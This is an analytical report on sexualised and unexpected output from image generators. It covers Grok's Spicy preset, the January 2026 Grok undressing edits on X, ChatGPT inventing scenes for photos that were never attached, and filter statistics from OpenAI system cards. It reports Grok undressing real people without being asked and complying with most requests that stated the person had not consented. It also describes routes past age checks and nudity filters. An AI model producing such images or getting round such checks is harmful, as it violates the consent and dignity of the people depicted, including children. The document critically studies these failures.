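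There was more information about Spicy, but most of it was informal. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported on a since-deleted post by an xAI employee about the mode's ability to produce nudity. Grok described Spicy as adding "provocative elements", but this is weak evidence because a chatbot's description of its own app may also be based only on the name. PetaPixel found it unclear which safeguards applied.

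xAI did have a relevant rule. In the acceptable use policy in force at the launch, xAI (2025) banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and sexualising children. The policy tells users what they may not do. It does not explain what Spicy will do with a picture of a real person, or whether a user who presses the button and gets a pornographic video has broken the rule.

These documents also contain no test results for the presets. OpenAI, by contrast, had published how often DALL·E 3 made suggestive pictures in its test. A comparable figure for Grok Imagine would be the share of ordinary stills that become sexual under each preset. xAI had already published less than its competitors about its language models. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted in July that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card.

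### The Verge's test

Jess Weatherbed, a reporter for the technology site The Verge, tried the feature on an iPhone in its first week. She described the results in The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). Her prompt was "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys", Coachella being a music festival in California. Grok returned more than 30 pictures, several of which showed the singer in revealing clothes. (In Ars Technica's *Grok generates fake Taylor Swift nudes without being asked* (2025), all of them do, but Weatherbed wrote "several".)

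Weatherbed opened a picture of Swift in a silver skirt and halter top, chose Spicy and confirmed her year of birth. The app did not require proof of age. It then generated a video in which Swift took off most of her clothes and danced topless. It was Weatherbed's first attempt at making a video, and she had not asked for nudity.

Weatherbed then made videos from other pictures generated by the same prompt. In some, Swift only swayed or gestured suggestively at her clothes, but in several she undressed. Weatherbed gave no totals, so we can't calculate a rate. But the undressing is unlikely to be a rare accident, since it happened on the first attempt and several more times.

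Some filters were working. When Weatherbed asked the picture generator directly for nude pictures of Swift or of people in general, she got blank squares. The generator made photorealistic pictures of children, and the app let her select Spicy for them, but the videos contained only ordinary movement in all her tests.

### Prompt, preset and model

The table sorts the result by its most likely source.

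| Part of the result | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Taylor Swift, the festival and the male companions | The prompt |
| Revealing clothes in several of the stills | The model, since the prompt didn't mention clothes |
| The silver outfit in the first video | The model drew it and the reporter selected it |
| A suggestive tone in the video | The preset |
| Undressing, where dancing or flirting would also have fitted | The preset and the model, in unknown proportions |
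| A crowd that took little notice | The model |

The undressing is the hardest part to trace to a cause, because xAI has not explained how the presets work. Spicy might add a hidden instruction to the request, much as DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts. It might use a differently trained version of the model. Or it might only relax the check on the finished video, in which case the model would sometimes undress people under Normal too, but the filter would block those videos before users saw them.

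The milder videos are evidence against a fixed instruction to undress the person every time, but a vaguer instruction such as "make it sexy" could have produced the whole range. A tester could help distinguish the explanations by animating the same still many times under Normal and many times under Spicy, then comparing how often the person undresses. Weatherbed's article reports no such comparison. The test would still leave some doubt unless the tester could see the videos that the filter blocked, and only xAI could provide that access.

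There is a little evidence that the model itself tends to produce adult content. In October, PiunikaWeb (2025) collected complaints from users about tighter moderation of videos made from uploaded pictures. One user said almost anything had worked before 15 October and some requests had still succeeded until 27 October, after which Grok rejected even cartoon breasts. Yet users thought the model still tended to make adult content, including from innocent uploads. If they were right, xAI had tightened the filter without changing what the model tended to produce. But annoyed users are not a representative sample, and they could not see inside the system.

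It is also debatable how far the nudity was unrequested. Someone who enters a year of birth to use a button called Spicy can expect something suggestive. EPIC (2025), an American privacy organisation, said that Spicy appeared only if the user had turned on an adult-content mode in the settings, which would make the warning clearer still. But "spicy" can mean flirtatious dancing as easily as nudity, and the app did not let the user choose between them. Weatherbed asked for a sexual tone at most, and Swift had not agreed to a sexual tone or to nudity.

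Spicy changed at least two of the three kinds of default: how the picture was interpreted and what content was allowed. Because of the second change, a user could get a topless video by asking for an ordinary picture and then selecting Spicy, even though a typed request for a nude picture of a celebrity returned a blank square. xAI seems to have either applied its nudity filter only to stills or made it much looser for video.

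The results with children suggest that xAI could make the effect of Spicy depend on who was in the picture. A similar restriction for real adults would have been harder, because the system would need to recognise a particular face, not just estimate an age. But the rules for DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen 3 already restricted pictures of real people in 2023 and 2024.

EPIC and 13 other organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate that August. Their letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2025), cites laws on children's online privacy and on unfair and deceptive business practices. The organisations acknowledged that xAI did not offer Spicy for uploaded photographs, but objected that Grok could generate a recognisable picture of a person from a name and then undress the person in it. The restriction on uploads therefore gave much less protection to people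 famous enough for the model to depict.

### Differences between women and men

Gizmodo made about two dozen Spicy videos of public figures in the week of the launch. The openly sexual ones showed women, while men generally did no more than take off their shirts. The sample is small and Grok blocked some of the videos, so the results support a difference in how Grok depicts women and men but don't show how large it is.

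*From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025) mentions reports of "nude or suggestive" videos of several stars, including the actor Timothée Chalamet. The phrase covers everything from a shirtless man to full nudity, so it doesn't contradict Gizmodo's finding.

Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has helped draft a law against pornographic deepfakes, told the BBC, "This is not misogyny by accident, it is by design". Firstpost quoted the remark in its report on Weatherbed's test. The tests can't establish whether xAI intended Grok Imagine to treat women and men differently. Early versions of DALL·E 3 also sexualised women more noticeably than men, so a model can do this without anyone at the company intending it. But OpenAI published that finding in 2023, so xAI had good reason to check for the problem before releasing a sexual preset two years later.

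### The edits of January 2026

The best-known scandal involving Grok's pictures began in late December 2025 and had a different cause. Users of X, Musk's social network, publicly asked the Grok account there to alter photographs of real women and children. According to The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), they asked it to remove clothes, add bikinis or put people in sexual positions. Grok posted the results publicly on X.

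These users got what they asked for, though the pictures were a terrible surprise to the people in them. To produce them, the system only had to accept a request it should have refused, without misreading a prompt or filling a gap in one. The users didn't need the Spicy preset, since they wrote their requests as ordinary posts.

To estimate how many of Grok's pictures were sexualised, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million pictures Grok produced over 11 days (The Star, *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days*, 2026). An AI tool classified 12,995 of the sampled pictures as sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). The New York Times also made a narrower estimate.

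| | CCDH | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 days, 29 December to 8 January | Nine days |
| Pictures by Grok | 4.6 million | More than 4.4 million |
| What it counted | Sexualised pictures of women, men and children | Sexualised pictures of women |
| Share | 65 percent | At least 41 percent |
| Estimated number | 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

The CCDH's calculation is simple:

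(12,995 / 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

With a random sample this large, the sampling error is only about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 pictures. Mistakes by the AI tool could change the estimate far more. If one in ten of the pictures it flagged were harmless, and it missed none that it should have flagged, the estimate would fall by 300,000.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH counted images of people in swimwear and other revealing clothes as sexualised, along with explicit scenes. The researchers did not look at the prompts, so the total mixes edited photographs of real people with pictures that Grok made entirely from text, and it does not separate what users requested from what the model added. It is reasonable to describe the result as three million sexualised images, but not as three million people undressed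 without consent.

The CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the pictures were sexualised images of children. That figure corresponds to about 100 pictures in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000.

### Restrictions and further tests

X first responded with a warning that put the responsibility on the people writing the requests. In a statement of 4 January, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok restricts AI image generation on X following outcry*, the company promised to remove illegal content, permanently suspend the accounts responsible and work with law enforcement, and said that anyone who used Grok to make such content would face consequences.

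On 9 January xAI limited the editing of existing pictures to paying users. Engadget pointed out that this turned the problem into a premium feature. The Star reported that users without a subscription could still edit pictures and undress the people in them. On 14 January X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people.

Reuters reporters then tested whether the restrictions worked. They gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 percent) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67 percent) in a second round later in January. With so few requests, the difference could be chance. Both rounds are strong evidence that the new restrictions were easy to get past, because the reporters had often told Grok outright what was wrong with the request.

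Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok for risks to teenagers in the mobile app, on the website and through its account on X. Its assessment of 22 January rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" (Common Sense Media, 2026). It found that Grok did not effectively identify teenagers, so they could easily reach adult features. According to its summary, Grok produced biased answers and sexually violent language even with "Kids Mode" on.

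The app stores rated the app suitable for teenagers, and xAI allowed people to use Grok from age 13 with a parent's permission. Much therefore depended on age checks like the one Weatherbed passed by entering a year of birth. The assessment covers the whole product, including conversation and companion characters, so the rating does not measure the video presets specifically.

Governments acted quickly. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* lists their responses in January:

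- Indonesia blocked access to Grok.
- Malaysia did the same after investigating indecent and offensive pictures on X.
- India ordered X to remove unlawful content, punish the users responsible, review Grok's technology and governance, and report back.
- France extended an existing investigation of X to include deepfakes.

Only the Indian order, as described there, addressed how the company ran Grok. Blocking Grok in one country stops the pictures there regardless of their cause, but it also stops every harmless use. An order to review the technology could in principle cover the defaults and filters.

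xAI's written rules later became more specific. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), published in May, lets people report sexual pictures of themselves, including AI-generated ones, without a Grok account. The company promises to remove pictures that break its rules within 48 hours of a valid request. In the acceptable use policy that took effect on 14 August, SpaceXSI (2026), as the AI company is now called, bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering a real person's likeness to show them in a sexual context. The policy in force when Spicy launched had only the general rule against pornographic likenesses.

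The reporting procedure helps after someone has found a picture of themselves. It would do little if the picture were already circulating on X, since copies can spread widely in 48 hours. The new ban is clearer than the old rule, but it is still a rule for users and does not specify what the system does to enforce it.

### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed separate lawsuits over Grok's sexual pictures. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as the first lawsuits by states against SpaceX. Both states accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws, according to *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (Chen, 2026).

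Virginia is suing SpaceX, X and xAI, alleging that they designed Grok without safeguards against explicit deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, and misled millions of Virginians about its protections. *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation. The total would depend heavily on whether a court counted each picture, each customer or each misleading statement as a violation.

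The states also allege that xAI built Spicy to produce nudity (Associated Press, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). Weatherbed's test and the employee's deleted post are consistent with that, but neither proves what xAI intended for pictures of real people. xAI could have meant the preset to undress fictional adults, and the lack of a filter could have let it undress Taylor Swift as well. A lawsuit might uncover internal instructions, training data or test results that could settle the question.

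According to Stanciuc, the states allege that Spicy produced sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. Linking Spicy to the January edits on X would need evidence, since users there typed their requests and xAI had not offered Spicy for uploaded photographs at launch. The link is much more direct for videos that people made in the app. Weatherbed got only ordinary movement when she tried Spicy on images of children, but one reporter's test in one week can't rule out failures elsewhere.

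SpaceX argued in a statement that the people who made prohibited content had deliberately violated its terms and worked aggressively to get around its safeguards, as reported in Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026). The company also said it takes action against such accounts and notifies law enforcement.

That may be true of some users, but in her test Weatherbed typed an innocent prompt and pressed a button that xAI had put in the app. The claim also fits poorly with the Reuters results, since a plain request that mentions the lack of consent is hardly an attempt to trick a filter.

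SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated in October, takes a similar position to the company's statement. It makes users responsible for their "User Content", which includes both what they type and what Grok produces. It also warns that the features and settings a user chooses can lead to inappropriate results. Taken literally, this makes the user responsible for nudity that a preset added and the user didn't request. A court might not accept that, particularly if the company never explained what the preset did.

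### Whether Spicy still exists

xAI's own pages do not settle whether the consumer app still has the preset. The acceptable use policy of August 2026 neither mentions Spicy nor announces its removal, and the same is true of the reporting page from May. For developers, the answer is clearer. The video documentation lets them set the length, shape and resolution of a video, and subjects every video to a content review, but describes no Spicy setting. Cloudflare's list of modes leaves it out as well.

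In January 2026, X announced limits on undressing real people. These limits did not end the Spicy preset, though some reports confused the matter by using "Spicy" for all of Grok's sexual pictures. The August policy has the same scope. It bans sexual pictures of real people and of children but does not ban nudity in general, so xAI could keep a Spicy preset for fictional adults without contradicting its own rules.

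## Requests to restore a photo that was never attached

In June 2026, some ChatGPT users who asked the chatbot to restore a photo but did not attach one received a strange, invented scene. They had not switched on any mode, whereas users who pressed Grok's Spicy button had some warning, however vague, that they would not get an ordinary result. TechNews' *未上傳檔案也能無中生有怪圖？* (2026), a report from a Taiwanese technology site, describes the ChatGPT pictures as often grotesque and surreal, and one showed a naked man with the head of a fish.

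The request itself loosened the defaults. A restoration prompt normally relies on the attached photo for its subject, so without the photo it has no subject and is about as underspecified as a prompt can be. The version that spread online also discouraged questions, although asking one would have been the simplest way to point out the missing file.

Here the model supplied the whole scene, whereas in most of the earlier cases it added something to a scene the user had described. Many of the people who tried the request knew there was no photo and wanted to see what would happen, so they didn't expect a proper restoration, though the fish head may still have surprised them.

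### Informal trials with ChatGPT and Gemini

A reporter tried the request on two chatbots for Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, and the chatbots failed in opposite situations.

| Chatbot | No attachment | Blank white image attached |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Pointed out that there was no image | Invented a scene |
| Gemini | Invented a scene | Returned the same white image |

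ChatGPT kept replying that the file was missing, even when the reporter insisted that there was one. When given a blank image, it produced pictures that were always weird and sometimes disgusting. Most of the pictures Gemini invented were odd but fairly harmless, though Android Authority found the third too disturbing to publish.

One reporter ran these trials informally and gave no totals, so the trials can't show how often either chatbot invents a picture. They also don't establish a consistent difference between the two. Other users had received pictures from ChatGPT without attaching anything, and the reporter's different result could be due to chance, a different version of the model or a change OpenAI had already made.

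A BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline describes a more serious problem, which may or may not be related. The security firm Mindgard slightly altered a widely shared prompt, which the BBC did not identify, and ChatGPT produced violent and sexual images that the text had not described. OpenAI said it had added safeguards, but Mindgard said it could still get concerning images afterwards.

### A likely explanation

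Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published a technical account of the episode. When the reporter asked ChatGPT what had happened, it called its picture a "hallucinated scene" and agreed it should have said there was nothing to restore. That describes the mistake fairly but is weak evidence about the cause, because a chatbot can write a plausible explanation without any record of how the picture was made. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who uncovered the violent and sexual images, believes ChatGPT's output reflects its training data. This is probably true of any image generator, and it doesn't explain why the restoration request had such odd results.

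The following explanation is an inference from how these systems generally work. A chat model can reply that a file is missing, but if it passes the request to the image generator, the generator will turn noise or image tokens into a picture whether or not the prompt names a subject. The words "restore" and "photo" suggest old or damaged pictures, so faded colours, scratches and old-fashioned clothes become more likely. The people and events in the picture have to come from the model's own tendencies.

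The results with the blank image fit this account. A system that checks only whether the user has attached a file would accept a white rectangle as a photo, and ChatGPT may have done something like that. Gemini's response to the same file was correct but unhelpful, because restoring a blank image leaves it blank. When no file was attached, Gemini may have treated the prompt as a request for a new picture.

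Android Authority's reporter also suspected that the request pushed the chatbot towards making a picture and discouraged it from asking about one. If so, the chat model could follow those two instructions but not the third, which was to restore the photo. Making any picture would satisfy more of the request than stopping to report a problem.

This explanation has a weakness, which is that "restored photo" should also produce many dull portraits, because most old photos show families, weddings and soldiers in uniform. People may have shared only the strangest results, but that probably doesn't fully explain the lack of dull ones, because the reporter got nothing normal from ChatGPT. The chat model may instead have treated the request as absurd and written an absurd prompt for the generator. As with the road sign in Scott's picture, we would need to see the rewritten prompt to tell whether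 the idea came from the chat model or the generator.

In the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which came out that September, OpenAI reports results for prompts it wrote to produce pictures that break its rules. It reports no test of innocent requests with something missing, so these tests could easily overlook a problem that begins with a forgotten attachment.

### The dispute over creativity

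People also disagreed about whether the pictures were good. An OpenAI employee took them as proof of machine creativity, while a critic saw recurring textures and excess detail.

The employee's view has some merit. Nobody had described a man with a fish's head, so a system that could only rearrange the contents of a prompt could not have produced one. However, image generators routinely add details that nobody requested, such as the dark green of a letter whose prompt named no colour. The model has much more to invent when the subject is missing, but that doesn't show that it invents in a different way.

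The critic's objection is about the pictures as a group. A single scene can look original until the tenth one has the same cracked surfaces and cluttered corners. That pattern would suggest that the model was falling back on a habit when it had no instructions. It wouldn't settle the argument, because painters have habits too, and a recurring brushstroke doesn't prove that a painter lacks imagination.

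A fairer test would be to collect every picture from a few hundred identical requests, including the boring ones, and measure how much their subjects and compositions vary. Even widely varied pictures would not help a user who forgot to attach the photo they wanted restored.

### When a question is worth asking

The obvious alternative to inventing a scene is to ask the user. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question by how much the answer should improve the result. In slightly simplified notation:

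V(a) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | o] ] − max_y E[U(y)]

Here a is the question, o is the user's answer, y is what the assistant produces, and U(y) is how much the user values it. The first term is the highest value the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the highest value it can expect without asking.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 people who request a restoration without a photo have forgotten to attach it, and the other 10 want to see what the assistant will invent. The first group values the restored photo at 1 and an invented scene at 0, while the second values an invented scene at 1. If the assistant invents a scene without asking, the expected value is 0.1. If it asks about the missing photo, the first group attaches it and the second tells the assistant to go ahead, so the expected value rises by 0.9 to 1.

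If only 10 in 100 had forgotten to attach the photo, the same question would be worth 0.1, and the trouble of answering it might outweigh the benefit. By this reasoning, inventing a scene was arguably the right response to many of the people who copied the request in June, because they wanted one. But someone who asks to skip the questions may be joking or may be in a hurry.

For ordinary prompts, the assistant has to choose among many possible questions. In the researchers' example of a family having breakfast, it could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

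### Training an assistant to ask

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions. They needed requests with known gaps, so they started with complete descriptions and removed parts of them:

1. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs from a public collection called DOCCI. A language model split each one into separate details, with a yes-or-no check for each, such as whether the car is red.
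2. They hid between 1 and 15 of the details, with a higher chance of hiding important ones. Another model turned the rest into a short, natural request.
3. The assistant saw only this request and asked questions one at a time. A second language model played the user. It had the full description but was under instructions to answer only what the assistant asked.
4. The assistant wrote a final description for the image generator, and a judge model counted how many of the hidden details were in it.

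The assistant's score was the share of the details hidden by the researchers that appeared in its final description, so seven out of ten scored 0.7. The assistant held 32 separate conversations for each request, and training favoured those that scored above the average for that request. If the average was 0.5, a score of 0.7 counted as +0.2. A detail that was easy to guess from the request would appear in most of the 32 descriptions, so guessing it earned little credit.

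The researchers trained one version with patient simulated users, who answered every question, and another with impatient ones, who could stop early. They tested both on 78 new requests. The table shows the percentage of hidden details recovered with patient users when the assistant asked no questions or exactly one per hidden detail.

| Assistant | No questions | One question per hidden detail |
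|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8 | 27.7 |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6 | 78.2 |
| Trained with impatient users | 18.2 | 76.4 |

Training made little difference when the assistant could not ask anything, so the improvement came from the conversations rather than better guesses. The untrained assistant's questions recovered only about 13 percentage points more than asking nothing did, which suggests that telling a chatbot to ask questions may not help much.

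Knowing when to stop asking questions was harder. In these tests, the number of questions matched the number of hidden details, which an assistant in real use would not know. When the trained assistants chose how many questions to ask, they generally asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 points less. Training with impatient users did not help with other impatient users. With a fixed number of questions, the version trained this way recovered 65.9 percent of the details, compared with 69.1 percent for the version trained with patient users.

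### Simulated users and real ones

Researchers can use a simulated user to test whether a question uncovers a detail they know is missing. The simulation can repeat the exercise thousands of times, which makes the training affordable. However, it can't show whether a real person would care about the detail, know the answer or be happier with the picture.

For that reason, the researchers also ran a study with 76 people recruited through Prolific, who completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to reproduce it and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping whenever they wanted. The system then made a single picture. Each person did three rounds with the untrained assistant and three with the version trained on patient users.

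| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final picture with one made from the participant's first prompt, using a measure much like the CLIP score in the DALL·E 3 experiment. The trained assistant's gain was nearly twice as large, but both gains were small. Participants had already written fairly full prompts, with a median of 74 words, which left less to ask about than a typical short request. The trained assistant had no significant advantage in rounds with zero or one answer, which again suggests that the improvement came from the questions.

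Participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, but each exchange took more reading and writing. The study measured time and words but not mental effort, so it is unknown whether this felt like less work.

Real participants stopped sooner with the better assistant, while the simulated impatient users stopped at random, regardless of how well the conversation was going. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they feel they have communicated enough, and that future simulations could include this.

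As in the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, participants were copying a picture they could see, so nearly every question had a definite answer. Someone with only a vague idea might have no opinion about the wood of the breakfast table and prefer to let the model choose. The study compared a trained questioner only with an untrained one, so it doesn't show whether asking questions works better than having a language model fill in the details, as DALL·E 3 did.

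The researchers also didn't test requests with a missing photo. A missing photo should be much easier to detect than an unstated preference, since an ordinary program can check for an attachment before any model generates an image. A blank white image would pass that check, so the system would also have to inspect the file's contents.

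## ChatGPT Images: the same prompts tested in instant and thinking mode

A chatbot that reasons about a request before drawing may notice a problem, such as a missing photo. OpenAI added this kind of reasoning to its image generator in April 2026, when it released ChatGPT Images 2.0 with an instant mode and a thinking mode. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the model compares the two modes on the same prompts. These were adversarial prompts, written to draw out pictures that break the provider's rules, rather than ordinary requests.

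### What thinking mode adds

OpenAI says that reasoning and web search let thinking mode produce a "well-researched and thought-through final image" even from a very short prompt. The Decoder reported that the mode can also generate up to eight matching images at once.

Suppose someone asks for a poster about Saturn. In instant mode, the model relies on what it learned in training. In thinking mode, it can look up the latest count of Saturn's moons and print it on the poster. That may make the poster more accurate, but it also adds a number the user didn't request.

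All ChatGPT users can make images, but OpenAI offers images with thinking only on its Plus, Pro and Business plans. People on the free plan therefore get instant mode.

Both modes use the same filters in the same order, which OpenAI later kept for Images 2.5. Safety classifiers check the request before it reaches the image generator. A monitoring model then checks all the text and pictures entering the generator, and finally the finished picture. For thinking mode, OpenAI also trained the model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones before drawing anything, so that it produces an altered, permitted picture.

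### The results

An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the picture broke its rules. The company then worked out which rule-breaking pictures its filters would have stopped, dividing the filters into a prompt check and an image check. Neither check seems to have blocked anything during the test, because a blocked prompt would have left no picture to grade.

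| Measure | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0% of all pictures) | 464 (6.7% of all pictures) |
| Rule-breaking pictures that the image check flagged | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Rule-breaking pictures that the prompt check flagged | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Rule-breaking pictures that only the prompt check flagged | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
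| Rule-breaking pictures that at least one check flagged | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Rule-breaking pictures that both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe outputs: harmless pictures plus flagged ones | 3,085 (99.1% of all pictures) | 6,886 (99.2% of all pictures) |

The image check did better than the prompt check in both modes, which makes sense because it examined the pictures themselves. The prompt check was still useful, since without it the number of missed pictures would have risen from 27 to 87 in instant mode and from 58 to 107 in thinking mode.

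The two checks also made fairly different mistakes. In thinking mode, the prompt check flagged 46 percent of the pictures that the image check missed, almost the same as its rate for all rule-breaking pictures. Pictures missed by the image check were therefore hardly more likely than other rule-breaking pictures to get past the prompt check. The mistakes overlapped more in instant mode, where the prompt check flagged 69 percent of the pictures that the image check missed, compared with 77 percent of all rule-breaking pictures.

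### Why the two totals are so close

Thinking mode produced far fewer rule-breaking pictures, yet almost the same share of its output would have reached the user and broken the rules. That share is the product of two numbers:

share getting through = share that breaks the rules × share of those that the checks miss

In instant mode, 22.0 percent of pictures broke the rules and the checks missed 3.9 percent of those, so about 0.9 percent of all pictures broke the rules undetected (0.220 × 0.039). In thinking mode, the figure was about 0.8 percent (0.067 × 0.125). Thinking mode produced rule-breaking pictures 3.3 times less often, but the checks missed a share of them that was 3.2 times larger, so the overall rate barely changed.

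The remaining gap is about 0.03 percentage points. Even if every picture counted as an independent result, the margin of error would be about 0.4 points either way, so the test found no real difference in how often a bad picture would get through.

The prompt check's success rate fell from 77 to 48 percent in thinking mode, but the checks did not necessarily work worse. A prompt that asks outright for gore is easy for both a reasoning model and a filter to recognise. If thinking mode had already turned most of those requests into something harmless, the remaining rule-breaking pictures would have come mainly from prompts that looked innocent, which are harder for a filter to catch. OpenAI could test this explanation by publishing whether the same prompts got through in both modes.

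The difference is much larger for people who want a picture of some kind. Out of every 1,000 pictures, the checks would have stopped about 211 rule-breaking ones in instant mode and 58 in thinking mode. In this test, thinking mainly replaced about 150 blocks per 1,000 with permitted pictures. OpenAI similarly cautions that the 22 percent does not indicate a weakness in instant mode as a whole, since the filters still protect it.

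### Repeated prompts

The thinking-mode total is larger because OpenAI reran the same 3,112 prompts after the first run produced too few rule-breaking pictures to measure the filters accurately. This was a sensible way to get more of them, but pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so 6,944 pictures from repeated prompts are weaker evidence than one picture from each of 6,944 different prompts.

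The total is also not a multiple of 3,112. Two complete runs with one picture per prompt would have produced 6,224 pictures, and three would have produced 9,336. Some runs may have been partial, or some requests may have produced several pictures or none. If thinking mode answered some prompts with a written refusal, the 6.7 percent would be a share of the pictures it made, not of the requests it received.

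A determined user can repeat a prompt too. If every prompt had the same 0.8 percent chance of getting a rule-breaking picture through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 8 percent of the time. The chance probably varies a lot from prompt to prompt, so most prompts keep failing and a few work quickly. OpenAI's repeated runs must contain some evidence about this, but the company published only the totals.

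### A different picture from the one requested

Safe transformation raises thinking mode's score in this test because any picture that doesn't break the rules counts as safe, whether or not it matches the prompt. A system that returned the same harmless picture for every request would score 100 percent.

OpenAI gives no example of a transformed request, but suppose someone asks for a photorealistic picture of a named senator taking a bribe. Thinking mode might draw an unnamed politician accepting an envelope instead. For an article about corruption in general, this is better than a refusal, and perhaps better than the original idea. But if the article is about that senator, the picture is useless, and a refusal would have made the problem clearer.

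An altered picture can do more harm when the user relies on it to be accurate. A nurse who requests a realistic wound for a training slide will probably notice if the model draws a light graze, but a student who wants a diagram of a chemical process may not notice a missing step. The model may also misjudge a harmless request and alter the picture needlessly. A block at least alerts the user to this mistake, whereas the user may mistake an altered picture for an ordinary poor result.

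Transformation therefore seems most appropriate when the forbidden part of a request is incidental and the user can see what has changed. For example, a history teacher who wants a picture of a battlefield can usually use one without severed limbs. Transformation is harder to defend when the forbidden part was the whole purpose of the request.

The system card does not address whether ChatGPT tells users that it has transformed a request. The technique, Safe Completions, comes from OpenAI's work on its text model GPT-5. A written answer can include a sentence about what was left out, but a picture can't easily do that, so any explanation has to come from the chat message beside it. Without one, the user can't tell a deliberate substitution from a mistake like the spider that lost the wrong leg, and may waste several attempts rewording the prompt.

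When OpenAI blocks a picture, it already gives developers some explanation. The error message posted in *API Issue* included both the category and the stage of the block. It would be odd to treat a similar note to users about a transformed picture as too dangerous, even though precise explanations might help people who are looking for gaps in the filters.

Such a note might also be easy to produce. Developers who used DALL·E 3 could already read its rewritten prompts. OpenAI does not describe how thinking mode alters a request, but if it also rewrites the prompt, ChatGPT could show the new version next to the picture.

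### Images 2.5 and 2.6

OpenAI published the system card for Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026. It covers the models Sunburst and Flare and reports results by model instead of by mode. OpenAI again used adversarial prompts, this time with three possible outcomes: a safe picture, a block, or a rule-breaking picture that the filters would have let through.

| System | Safe picture | Blocked | Rule-breaking picture shown |
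|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

The April and September tests are not comparable, so Sunburst's 1.09 percent is not necessarily worse than the 0.9 percent from April. Images 2.0 itself got 1.64 percent in September, nearly twice its share in either mode in April, so OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or something else about the test. OpenAI also didn't report in the September card which mode Images 2.0 ran in.

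Each system received the same prompts, so OpenAI compared them with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two systems had different outcomes. Both new models had significantly more safe pictures and significantly fewer blocks than Images 2.0. The fall in rule-breaking pictures was not statistically significant for either model. As with thinking mode in April, the clearest change was the rise in permitted pictures. OpenAI does not report how many of these were safe transformations.

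The results by policy area show how much the outcome depends on the subject:

| Policy area | Sunburst: safe picture | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: rule-breaking picture shown | Images 2.0: rule-breaking picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
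| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

People who try to get a forbidden sexual picture usually get nothing, while those who try to get a forbidden political one usually get a permitted picture. OpenAI may block sexual requests more strictly, or political prompts may be easier to answer with something harmless. The "Other" group includes religious figures and compromising pictures of real people, so the invented request about the senator might belong there.

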